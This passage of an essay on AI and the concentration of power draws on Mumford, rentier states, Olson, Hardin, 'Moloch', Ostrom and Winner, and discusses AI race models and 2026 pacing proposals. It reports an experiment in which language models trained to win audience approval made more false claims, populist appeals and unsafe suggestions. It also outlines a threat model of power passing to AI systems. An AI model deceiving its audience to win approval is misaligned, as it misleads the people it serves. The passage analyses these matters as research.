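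Dictators depend on people too, though less obviously. They need officials to carry out their policies and police to turn up for work, and they have to worry about coups and uprisings.

AI could weaken this dependence. If AI systems do most of the work, they will also generate most of the tax revenue, and the government will have less to gain from a skilled and healthy population. People in the courts and ministries now apply the law with some discretion. AI systems that draft and interpret legislation would leave less room for that, and might make the law so complicated that nobody could use it without AI.

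The security forces are the most important case, and the one where the argument most resembles Mumford's. A government can't treat its soldiers and police, or the population they come from, too badly, because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons might not refuse, and AI surveillance could allow a government to stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers will find AI officials attractive partly because, as long as someone controls them successfully, they don't build rival power bases, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. The human officials they would replace correspond to Mumford's disobedient servomechanisms.

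If developers trained military and police AI to refuse unlawful orders, rulers would still face some of the check that human soldiers and police provide. But someone would have to decide which orders count as unlawful, and a government intent on tyranny would presumably want to make that decision itself.

Dependence doesn't guarantee rights either, as Mumford's own main example shows. The pharaohs needed an enormous number of workers, who got food and strict discipline in return but no political rights. Slave owners also depended completely on the people they enslaved. Being needed gives people leverage only when they can withhold their cooperation together and survive the punishment. Conversely, rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work or fight, though they do vote.

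Kulveit and colleagues make a more modest claim that is consistent with these examples. Past systems depended on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. On this view, that dependence sets a minimum for how well people live, and institutions, organisation and luck determine how far above it they are. Losing that minimum would still be very bad.

### What the oil states show

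No state has yet replaced its people with AI, so the recent writers look for evidence in countries that depend on oil revenue. As Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea of the "rentier state", whose treasury receives large payments directly from abroad, in a 1970 essay on Iran. Because such a state can grow without taxing its citizens, it is more independent of them and better able to buy off pressure groups or coerce dissidents. Later scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan. Kulveit and colleagues treat rentier states as a partial preview of states funded by AI profits.

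*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) states the comparison much more strongly. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and that a core reason is that their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich countries whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on jobs and services for citizens. The Gulf monarchies are better examples of Mumford's bribe, since their citizens get a good deal of comfort and little say in government. The paper's remedy, a "token tax" on AI, could also leave a government relying on AI revenue, the very situation the paper warns about.

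Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. The main difficulty is that oil-rich autocracies may have been autocratic for other reasons. If the Gulf monarchies would have remained monarchies without oil, comparing them with Denmark doesn't show that oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to follow the same countries over time. After controlling for fixed differences between countries, they found no evidence of a resource curse.

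Using the same data and models, Andersen and Ross conceded in *The Big Oil Change* that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They attributed the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s gained control of oil income that foreign companies had previously taken. This helps the argument about AI, because the theory predicts an effect only when the money reaches the state. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

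Smith and Waldner still disagree, because they think any political resource curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. In their view, the small states on the peninsula's eastern shore distort the statistics through survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. When they correct for this, the evidence for a curse disappears. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Oil revenue arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Mexico and Indonesia became democracies at the end of the twentieth century while producing a lot of oil. Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may even have helped new democracies consolidate in some regions.

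The evidence against a general resource curse is strong enough that the rentier state can't serve as proof of what AI will do. If the effect is real, it seems mainly to keep existing autocracies in power. Norway already had a long democratic tradition and a capable civil service when it became oil-rich, and it remains a democracy. A democracy that starts to live on AI revenue might do equally well, at least if its institutions are already sound.

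But oil is a weak test of the theory, because it replaces people only as a source of revenue. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, staff its ministries and guard its palaces. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money but still lost power in 1979. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that he had not ruled in alliance with any independent social class. The example suggests that money alone can't replace support, but it doesn't show what would happen if a ruler could also replace the army. Mumford's passage and the recent argument are both about that situation, for which there are no historical cases.

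### Who would rule, and what people could do about it

Mumford gave several answers about who would be in charge. Loeb notes that near the start of the 1967 volume he warned that a "dominant minority" would create a planet-wide structure designed to operate automatically. He told a friend in a letter that everyone's life would be in the hands of "those who control the system". Yet in the 1964 essay he placed authority in the system itself and described its managers and scientists as trapped by the organisation they had invented. By 1970 he gave the commanding position to "the Central Computer", a new divine king. The most consistent reading is probably that a minority builds the system and enjoys its rewards but can't really direct it.

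Mumford's view is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues than a simple contrast between rule by an elite and rule by nobody suggests. They acknowledge that AI might concentrate power in a few people, but they also want readers to consider that much of it could pass to AI systems. Citizens might go on voting and politicians signing laws while both relied on advice they could not check. In the extreme case, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as a nuisance. Whether anyone still controls the system matters in practice, because other people can bargain with or overthrow a minority that steers it, but replacing rulers who have lost control achieves very little.

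Mumford's electronic king was in one respect less capable than the systems recent writers have in mind. Loeb explains that Mumford regarded a computer as a closed system that could follow programs but not invent new ones, and thought the human mind would always be qualitatively better. This gave Mumford a reason, which no longer holds, to expect that some people would remain necessary.

Mumford's remedy was to put people back into technology at every stage and to accept less output in exchange for more choice. He suggested redesigning cities for walkers, using leisure for skilled work that mass production can't do, and giving mothers back the initiative in childbirth. His favourite symbol was the astronaut John Glenn, who survived a fault in his capsule's automatic controls by intervening himself. Mumford also thought that the megamachine drew its strength from the myth that it was irresistible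 and, for those who didn't oppose it, beneficial. He thought people who stopped believing this could leave, and *The Pentagon of Power* (1970) closes with the image of a "technocratic prison" whose gates open as soon as people choose to walk out.

Mumford's remedy of walking out is a good strategy against a pharaoh, whose machine stops when the workers go home, but a poor one against a system that can run without them. It therefore fits the megamachine he described in 1966, which had hidden but essential human parts, much better than the one in his 1964 passage. People who want to use the remedy have to do so before automation is complete.

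Kulveit and colleagues propose other ways to preserve human influence. They suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems can own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue that would partly pay to keep people involved in important sectors. They would require AI systems or their outputs to be understandable, and would track the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it. They also want AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. Mumford would probably have disliked this last idea, since he insisted twice in the 1964 essay that life cannot be delegated.

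Both remedies require giving something up. Mumford wanted people to give up quantity "gladly", whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost through a restriction, the harder companies and governments will try to get around it. Mumford knew that rivalry was part of the problem, and wrote in 1970 that a constant threat of war was the surest way to hold the megamachine together. But the proposals in his 1964 essay don't address how one country could cut back its system while its enemies kept theirs.

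## The tragedy of the commons, "Moloch" and AI races

Mumford's essay left open how one country could cut back its technology while its enemies kept theirs. In the same decade, an economist and a biologist each described the general form of that problem without relying on a theory of technology. They asked why people who would all prefer the same outcome, and who fully understand their situation, often fail to achieve it.

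### Farmers, herdsmen and the arithmetic of ruin

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson attacked the common assumption that people with a shared interest will organise to pursue it. Suppose all wheat farmers would gain from a law that raised the price of wheat. A farmer who pays for lobbying bears the whole cost of that contribution but gets only a tiny fraction of the benefit, and would get the same benefit if others paid. Economists call the law a public good because nobody can keep its benefits from those who didn't pay. Each farmer therefore has a reason to leave the lobbying to others, and the group lobbies less than its members want.

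Olson thought small groups do better because each member's share of the benefit is larger, and one member may gain enough to pay for the whole thing alone, as a dominant shipping company might maintain a lighthouse that its smaller rivals use for free. A large group usually needs what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. For example, a farmers' association can offer cheap insurance to members only, and a state collects taxes instead of asking for donations.

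Three years later, the American biologist Garrett Hardin described people using up something they share in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). His example was a pasture open to all. Such a pasture may work well for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the number of people and cattle low. Once life becomes more secure, each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. He would get all the proceeds from selling it, while all the herdsmen would share the damage from overgrazing, so he adds the animal, and the others do the same.

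Suppose ten owners share a pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 2, split equally among all ten. If only one owner adds an animal, that owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. If all ten add one, each gains 1 but loses 0.2 for each of the ten animals, or 2 in total, so each is 1 worse off than if nobody had added any.

Each owner does better by adding an animal, whatever the others do. If the other nine have already added one, an owner who holds back loses 1.8 and can reduce that loss to 1 by adding one too.

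More generally, suppose an extra animal brings its owner a gain *b* and imposes a total cost *c*, shared equally among *n* owners. The animal benefits its owner when *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, and harms the group when *b* is less than *c*. With a gain of 1 and a cost of 2, both conditions hold when there are more than two owners. A sole owner would bear the full cost and so would not add the animal. Olson's farmers face the same problem with gains and costs reversed, since a contribution that costs 1 and is worth 2 in total to ten people returns only 0.2 to the contributor.

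Hardin did not expect appeals to conscience to work, because they restrain only the conscientious, who are then at a disadvantage to everyone else. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines that people vote for because they want others to comply too. His real subject was population growth, and he wanted to use such coercion to limit the freedom to have children. That proposal is much more objectionable than a limit on cattle, but his reasoning about the pasture doesn't depend on it.

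### When agreement is enough

A coordination problem in the strict sense is easier to solve than these failures, although people often use the term for both. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967. The government had to choose a date and make sure everyone knew it, but it hardly needed to punish drivers who stayed on the left, because they risked a head-on collision. Once people expect each other to follow such an agreement, nobody gains by breaking it.

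The ten owners could agree to add no animals, and each could sincerely want the agreement to hold, but each would still be 0.8 better off by breaking it. They need some way to remove that gain, such as a fine of more than 0.8 and someone to count the cattle.

Game theorists call an intermediate case an assurance game. Suppose the owners help each other at harvest time, and would withdraw help worth 1 from the first owner to add an extra animal. An owner who added one alone would then be 0.2 worse off. If everyone is adding animals, however, nobody can punish anyone, and each owner again gains by adding one. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on whether the owners can trust each other, and for that they need a reliable count of the cattle more than they need fines.

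### Competition as Moloch

Most people who worry about AI know this problem as "Moloch". In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children, represents much of what is cruel in modern civilisation. Alexander asked who is responsible for arrangements that nobody would choose, and answered that often nobody is, because each person is responding sensibly to what the others do.

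The essay has ten main examples:

- the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray
- an auction for a dollar in which the runner-up also has to pay, so that bids can rise above a dollar
- fish farmers who pollute the lake they share
- populations that grow until they have only just enough to eat
- firms that must treat workers badly to match their competitors' prices
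- couples who both take jobs to outbid other couples for houses near good schools
- the spread of farming, which fed more people but may have made them less healthy
- arms races
- cancer, in which cells that multiply fastest crowd out the rest and kill the body
- governments that cut taxes to attract business from each other

Alexander added education, science, government corruption and the US Congress as more complicated cases.

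The fish farming example is Olson's problem with larger numbers. A thousand farms on a lake each earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes any money. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off and earns $999 while the others earn $699. Others copy him. Once 400 farmers have switched their filters off, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone used filters, and the farmers still using filters earn $300.

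Alexander drew a much stronger conclusion than Olson or Hardin had. Suppose people compete for one thing, such as profit, and someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else, such as leisure. Those who make the trade win, and the others must copy them or disappear. Afterwards everyone is in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the leisure. If this keeps happening, competitors eventually give up everything they value that they can trade for an advantage.

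Besides a shared pasture, this requires lasting competition so severe that anyone who falls behind does not survive. A baker who closes on Sundays earns less than one who doesn't, but may still stay in business for forty years. The examples also mix deliberate choice with selection. Fish farmers choose to switch off their filters, while cancer cells spread only because the fastest-growing ones leave the most descendants.

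Alexander recognised that the world is not nearly as bad as his argument implies, and he listed four restraints. The first is excess resources, which let people do things that don't help them compete. The second is physical limits, since even a slave owner who cares only about output has to let people eat and sleep. The third, which he called utility maximisation, is that competitors often have to please people to win, as firms do with customers and politicians with voters. The fourth is coordination, through governments, customs and treaties.

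Alexander feared that technology would weaken these restraints. Machines don't need sleep, and an economy in which machines do the work and much of the buying depends less on pleasing people. This is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues named implicit alignment more than ten years later. Their account is more developed, with separate mechanisms for the economy, culture and the state, but Alexander had already seen that markets and elections serve people partly because they still depend on them.

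Scott Alexander considered whether a strong ruler could wall off a society from competition and concluded that less restrained foreign societies would overwhelm it. He was answering reactionary writers, including Nick Land, who thought people should submit to such forces. Alexander thought the only way out was something powerful enough to end competition everywhere. He called it a Gardener, meaning a superintelligent AI whose goals matched what people want.

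The Gardener would end the trap as a single owner ends overgrazing, because it would bear all the harm itself. But it might also count as disempowerment by Kulveit's definition, since people would depend permanently on its goodwill. Developers would also have to get its values right while racing to build it first, and according to the essay, this kind of competition destroys such care.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, by the blogger Nintil, replies that the essay is too pessimistic. Nintil argues that people don't have to be saints for kindness to win, and that it may be enough to assume they are 95% selfish instead of 100%. To test this, we can suppose that each owner gives other people's losses a twentieth of the weight of their own. In the example of the ten owners, an extra animal costs the other nine a total of 1.8, which the owner counts as 0.09. The owner is still 0.71 ahead and still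 adds the animal. In a large group, slight kindness stops people only when the damage is more than about twenty times the private gain. An extra animal is unlikely to do that much damage, but a catastrophe could, and slight kindness could then be enough provided that people believe the catastrophe is likely enough. Nintil's point may therefore apply better to AI than to fish farming.

### A model of an AI race

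Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out the consequences of this kind of competition for teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
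- *µ* measures how much capability matters. When it is small, the teams are close together and cutting corners can easily decide the race.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

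In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because a winning rival would have avoided disaster with the same probability *s*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* is at least *en*.

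If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners and the strong ones are more careful. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. The leader can maintain a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up has an incentive to take bigger risks and overtake it, so a leader with a close rival has to be reckless to stay ahead.

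The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, as Olson would have expected. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and it is unlikely that all five will be weak.

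More surprisingly, the danger in this model is always lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Partial knowledge isn't always safer than full knowledge, however. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 0.4, the risk is about 82% if each team knows just its own capability and 73% if both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were in something like the state of knowing no one's capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is no longer true, because companies compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks. Openness about capabilities may therefore increase the danger in a way that its supporters overlook. The model does not show that openness about *safety* is harmful, though, because it doesn't include teams that are unsure how careful their rivals are being.

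The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on simplifying assumptions, such as a single winner and precautions that never help to sell a product. The model also assumes that the teams agree about how dangerous each level of safety is. Real developers disagree, and the one that thinks the danger is smallest will tend to take the fewest precautions, which could make a real race worse than the model. On the other hand, the teams in the model can't make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing to leave the equilibrium, all of which change the conditions of the race rather than relying on the teams to behave better under the existing ones.

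### Training language models to win

The race model is about developers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience could corrupt the AI systems themselves. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

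A model wrote two versions of each message. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played twenty people with different personalities, who each explained what they thought and chose a version. El and Zou trained the writing models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other problems.

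The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained self.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% to 6.41% |
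| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% to 5.53% |

One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. One social media post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both increased for both models. These changes occurred even though the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell.

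These increases are real but mostly small. Even after disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, more than 95% of the posts contained none. It is also doubtful that the models won because of their false statements. Llama's sales pitches gained about six points while false claims rose by only a third of a point, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something else. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's false claims in sales rose by 57%, but its win rate barely changed.

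The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou described its members by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, 13 of the 20 measured changes were for the worse, compared with 18 of 20 with the biographies.

A simulated audience can show which way a given pressure pushes a model, but it can't buy the watch case, discover that it isn't silicone and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge to punish made-up claims, which might reduce the problem. They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the persuasive skill carries over to real people, but the test didn't measure whether honest sellers would lose customers to dishonest ones over months of trading.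 The simulation would be more realistic if AI assistants did people's shopping, since the customers would then be language models too.

The experiment also reproduces only part of the trap described in Alexander's essay. Each model learned to please an audience, but no rival responded to its success by lying more. OpenAI's service for customising its models refused El and Zou's election data, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

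### Commons that lasted

Hardin wrote as if users of a commons could avoid ruining it only by submitting to an outside authority or a private owner. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had sustained a commons without either. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described farmers in the Swiss village of Törbel, who had shared alpine meadows for centuries. A rule from 1517 allowed each farmer to send only as many cows to the mountain as he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check because everyone could see how much hay a neighbour had. Spanish irrigators and Japanese villagers had equally durable arrangements.

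Ostrom didn't claim that this always works, and her book includes fisheries in Turkey and elsewhere that failed. She compared the cases and found that the lasting ones tended to have eight features:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
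4. Monitors watch the resource and the users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
6. People have a cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities let the users organise themselves.
8. In large systems, small groups operate within bigger ones.

These features change the payoffs in the example of the ten owners. A user who expects neighbours to notice an extra cow and impose a fine no longer gains 0.8 by adding it. This is still mutual coercion, but the users impose it themselves. In laboratory experiments published in 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found that just letting players talk to each other raised cooperation considerably, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. That result is hard to explain by rational selfishness alone. Hardin later accepted that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons.

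### Could AI developers do the same?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers warn that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

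Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it might be an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would want to keep racing even if it knew for certain that its rivals had stopped, because it expects to win safely and become enormously rich, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to deter it. In an assurance game, the company would prefer to stop too, because it fears losing control of what it builds, so it mainly needs proof that the others have stopped. The signers' statements fit an assurance game better. For example, Micah Carroll of OpenAI fears an international race that no nation wins. But signers are a self-selected minority of employees (about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, by one count that Mowshowitz quotes), and the people who decide for a company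 or a government may feel differently.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that competition can also promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that some responsible practice is possible and attracts recruits because of it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because the careful company gets a private reward. It probably works best for affordable practices that recruits and customers can see. Slowing down is expensive, and Amodei admits that a company influences others more when it leads, although leading also speeds up the whole field.

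Amodei therefore proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

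The gap between the 14 days a leading company will wait alone and the 60 to 90 days its chief executive says everyone should wait together indicates roughly how strong the trap is. The measure is rough because, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports, the company's own delay could grow. Anthropic's ability to wait at all fits the race model, in which a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. A two-week delay may also do the company little harm, and investors didn't seem to mind it. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

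Few AI developers are at the frontier, which gives them one clear advantage over Ostrom's farmers. Several of her other conditions are missing or only partly in place.

The boundary is uncertain. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was absent from the letter, and Axios reports fears in the United States that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where models that anyone can download are catching up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely domestic limit would not last long enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

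Monitoring looks more promising. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and has begun working with them. Inspecting a Chinese laboratory is much harder, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. There is also little agreement on what the monitors should count. Villagers in Törbel could count cows, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in operation.

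A company that breaks a voluntary limit pays no fine and faces nothing like Ostrom's graduated penalties. Some lawmakers nevertheless want the companies to act before a law forces them to. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to work together to slow down.

Such cooperation could break competition law. Firms that want high prices face the same dilemma as the herdsmen, because each gains by undercutting the others. Competition law is designed to keep them in that dilemma because customers benefit from it. An agreement to build AI more slowly could protect the public, or it could protect the companies that are already ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, regard the industry's request for an exemption from competition law as a ruse. Karpf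 (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

The most important difference from Törbel may be the one behind Karpf's question, which is who bears the harm. Farmers who overgrazed the meadow went hungry themselves. If an AI company takes too much risk, most of the harm may fall on people who have no part in its decisions, so self-government by the companies would leave out most of those affected. The farmers also had centuries to correct their mistakes, and grass grows back. Ostrom's work is good reason to think competitors can restrain themselves, but AI developers would need to quickly bring the public and foreign rivals into any agreement.

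### A different remedy

This tradition's argument doesn't require technology to be autonomous. Olson's farmers and Hardin's herdsmen know what they are doing and could do otherwise. The argument requires only rational people, gains that go to one person while the losses fall on many, and no enforceable agreement between them. It would apply equally to a society whose technology had stopped changing, as Hardin's pasture example shows.

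Ellul saw that a group which refuses an efficient method loses to one that adopts it, and concluded that refusal was hopeless. On Olson's reasoning, refusing *alone* is hopeless, so it makes sense for groups to agree to refuse together and to check that they all do. Governments did this under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that were excellent refrigerants but were destroying the ozone layer, and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the agreement. Ellul could fairly object that industry soon had substitutes, so one technique merely replaced another. Agreements to give up something useful that has no substitute are much rarer, and an agreement to slow AI development might be one of those.

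The remedy also assumes an enforcer that is able to do the job and has a reason to do it well. Hardin's mutual coercion works through a state that answers to the people it coerces. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI could end states' dependence on people, states would become less reliable enforcers as AI advanced. In that case, people would be better off making such agreements while governments still depend on their citizens.

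## Winner's technological drift and slow failure through measurable targets

The people in Winner's *Autonomous Technology* understand their situation less well than Hardin's herdsmen, who know what they are doing to the pasture. Some don't foresee what a technology will do to them, and others gradually forget what they wanted it for. Christiano's account of slow failure with AI is mostly about losing sight of a purpose, so it resembles only part of Winner's theory.

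Winner examined the idea of runaway technology without simply endorsing it. He admitted that his approach was one-sided and that similar ideas had sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies. Such ideas could also serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed technology for the extent of the Nazi regime's crimes, and Winner thought this defence failed.

### Drift and the snowmobile

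Technological drift starts with ordinary inventions. People introduce each one for a narrow purpose, and its effects then combine with those of all the others. Nobody controls these combined effects, even though every tool still has a user who controls it.

Winner regarded unforeseen consequences as an old problem, since the Athenian statesman Solon had already warned that nobody can tell how an action will end. He was more interested in consequences that people could have foreseen. For example, anyone could have predicted that cities would get louder, and set limits before the noise became a danger to health. Winner thought people rarely do this because they expect inventions to bring unplanned benefits and don't want to prevent them. Drift is therefore partly a choice, and he called it "a voluntary determinism".

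Drift is also a problem for democracy, for a different reason from the one Olson gave. People can't organise against a harm they don't foresee, and by the time they notice it, they may only be able to ask for compensation.

Winner's best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi, in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher there began using a snowmobile for fishing trips. Reindeer herders soon adopted snowmobiles in place of skis and dog sleds because they were much faster. The herders could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people. The reindeer went wild, and herders could then catch them only with snowmobiles.

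Reindeer numbers fell, possibly because the snowmobile chases put too much strain on pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their reindeer and leave herding. Some who left became wage labourers or had no work, which was previously unheard of. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became an unequal one. The herders had adopted snowmobiles to round up reindeer faster, and nobody had chosen these other effects.

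Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, reports that everyone in the Sevettijärvi community made at least part of their living from reindeer in 1951, but only 25% did in 2002. Itkonen blames both mechanisation and a government policy of concentrating the animals in fewer hands, so the snowmobile can't explain the whole decline.

The snowmobile had different effects elsewhere. In Utsjoki, another Sámi area of Finland, Müller-Wille found that leading herders introduced it themselves and that it allowed more roundups in a season. Stammler (2009) argues in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?* that the snowmobile was less revolutionary on the Russian tundra than in Finland. These comparisons support Pelto's view that neither the technology nor the culture alone explains what happened.

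### What a technology requires

The wild reindeer also illustrate what Winner called the technological imperative, which is close to Ellul's necessary linking of techniques. People who want a technology's results have to supply whatever it needs to work. Cars need roads, fuel and repair shops. Heart transplants need donor hearts, which became scarce once the operation existed.

The technology doesn't work unless these requirements are met, so they aren't side effects. Winner thought they gain moral force once people depend on the technology. If a town runs on electricity, somebody who opposes a new power station seems to be opposing light and heat. Requirements can also take effect before the technology arrives, as when a poor country reorganises its schools and laws for industries it doesn't have yet.

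Winner compared this to having a child, which commits parents to many later actions they may not have thought about beforehand. The comparison shows why a decision can be free while most of the decisions that follow from it are not.

### Goals that change to fit the means

In what Winner calls reverse adaptation, people change their goals to suit the tools they have, rather than choosing tools to suit their goals. His clearest example is the multiple-choice test. American universities used such tests to select students, and a computer could score them cheaply, but they couldn't measure how well someone wrote. Although the tests were meant to measure education, they began to determine what education consisted of. Pupils practised for them, and teachers told officials at the testing organisation that schools would not value writing unless the test required it.

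Winner thought large organisations do something similar with the public's goals. He described five ways in which they avoid depending on goals that other people set:

- They control their markets, for instance by buying their suppliers or signing long contracts.
- They influence the politicians and regulators who are supposed to supervise them.
- They look for a new mission when the old one ends, as the American space agency NASA did after the moon landings.
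- They use advertising to create demand for what they can already produce.
- They announce a threat or a shortage that only their own growth can solve.

Power companies combined the last two methods when they spent millions advertising electrical appliances and also warned of an energy crisis.

Winner often writes as though an organisation itself wanted to survive, but he noted that the people in it still think and act. Their motives are usually ordinary, such as keeping their jobs. He did not claim that all large organisations behave like this. He suggested testing the theory by working out how much of the US federal budget goes to goals the public chose and how much to goals the organisations promoted. He didn't do this himself, so he had a plausible hypothesis and some good examples, but no measure of how common the problem was.

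### When nobody understands the whole

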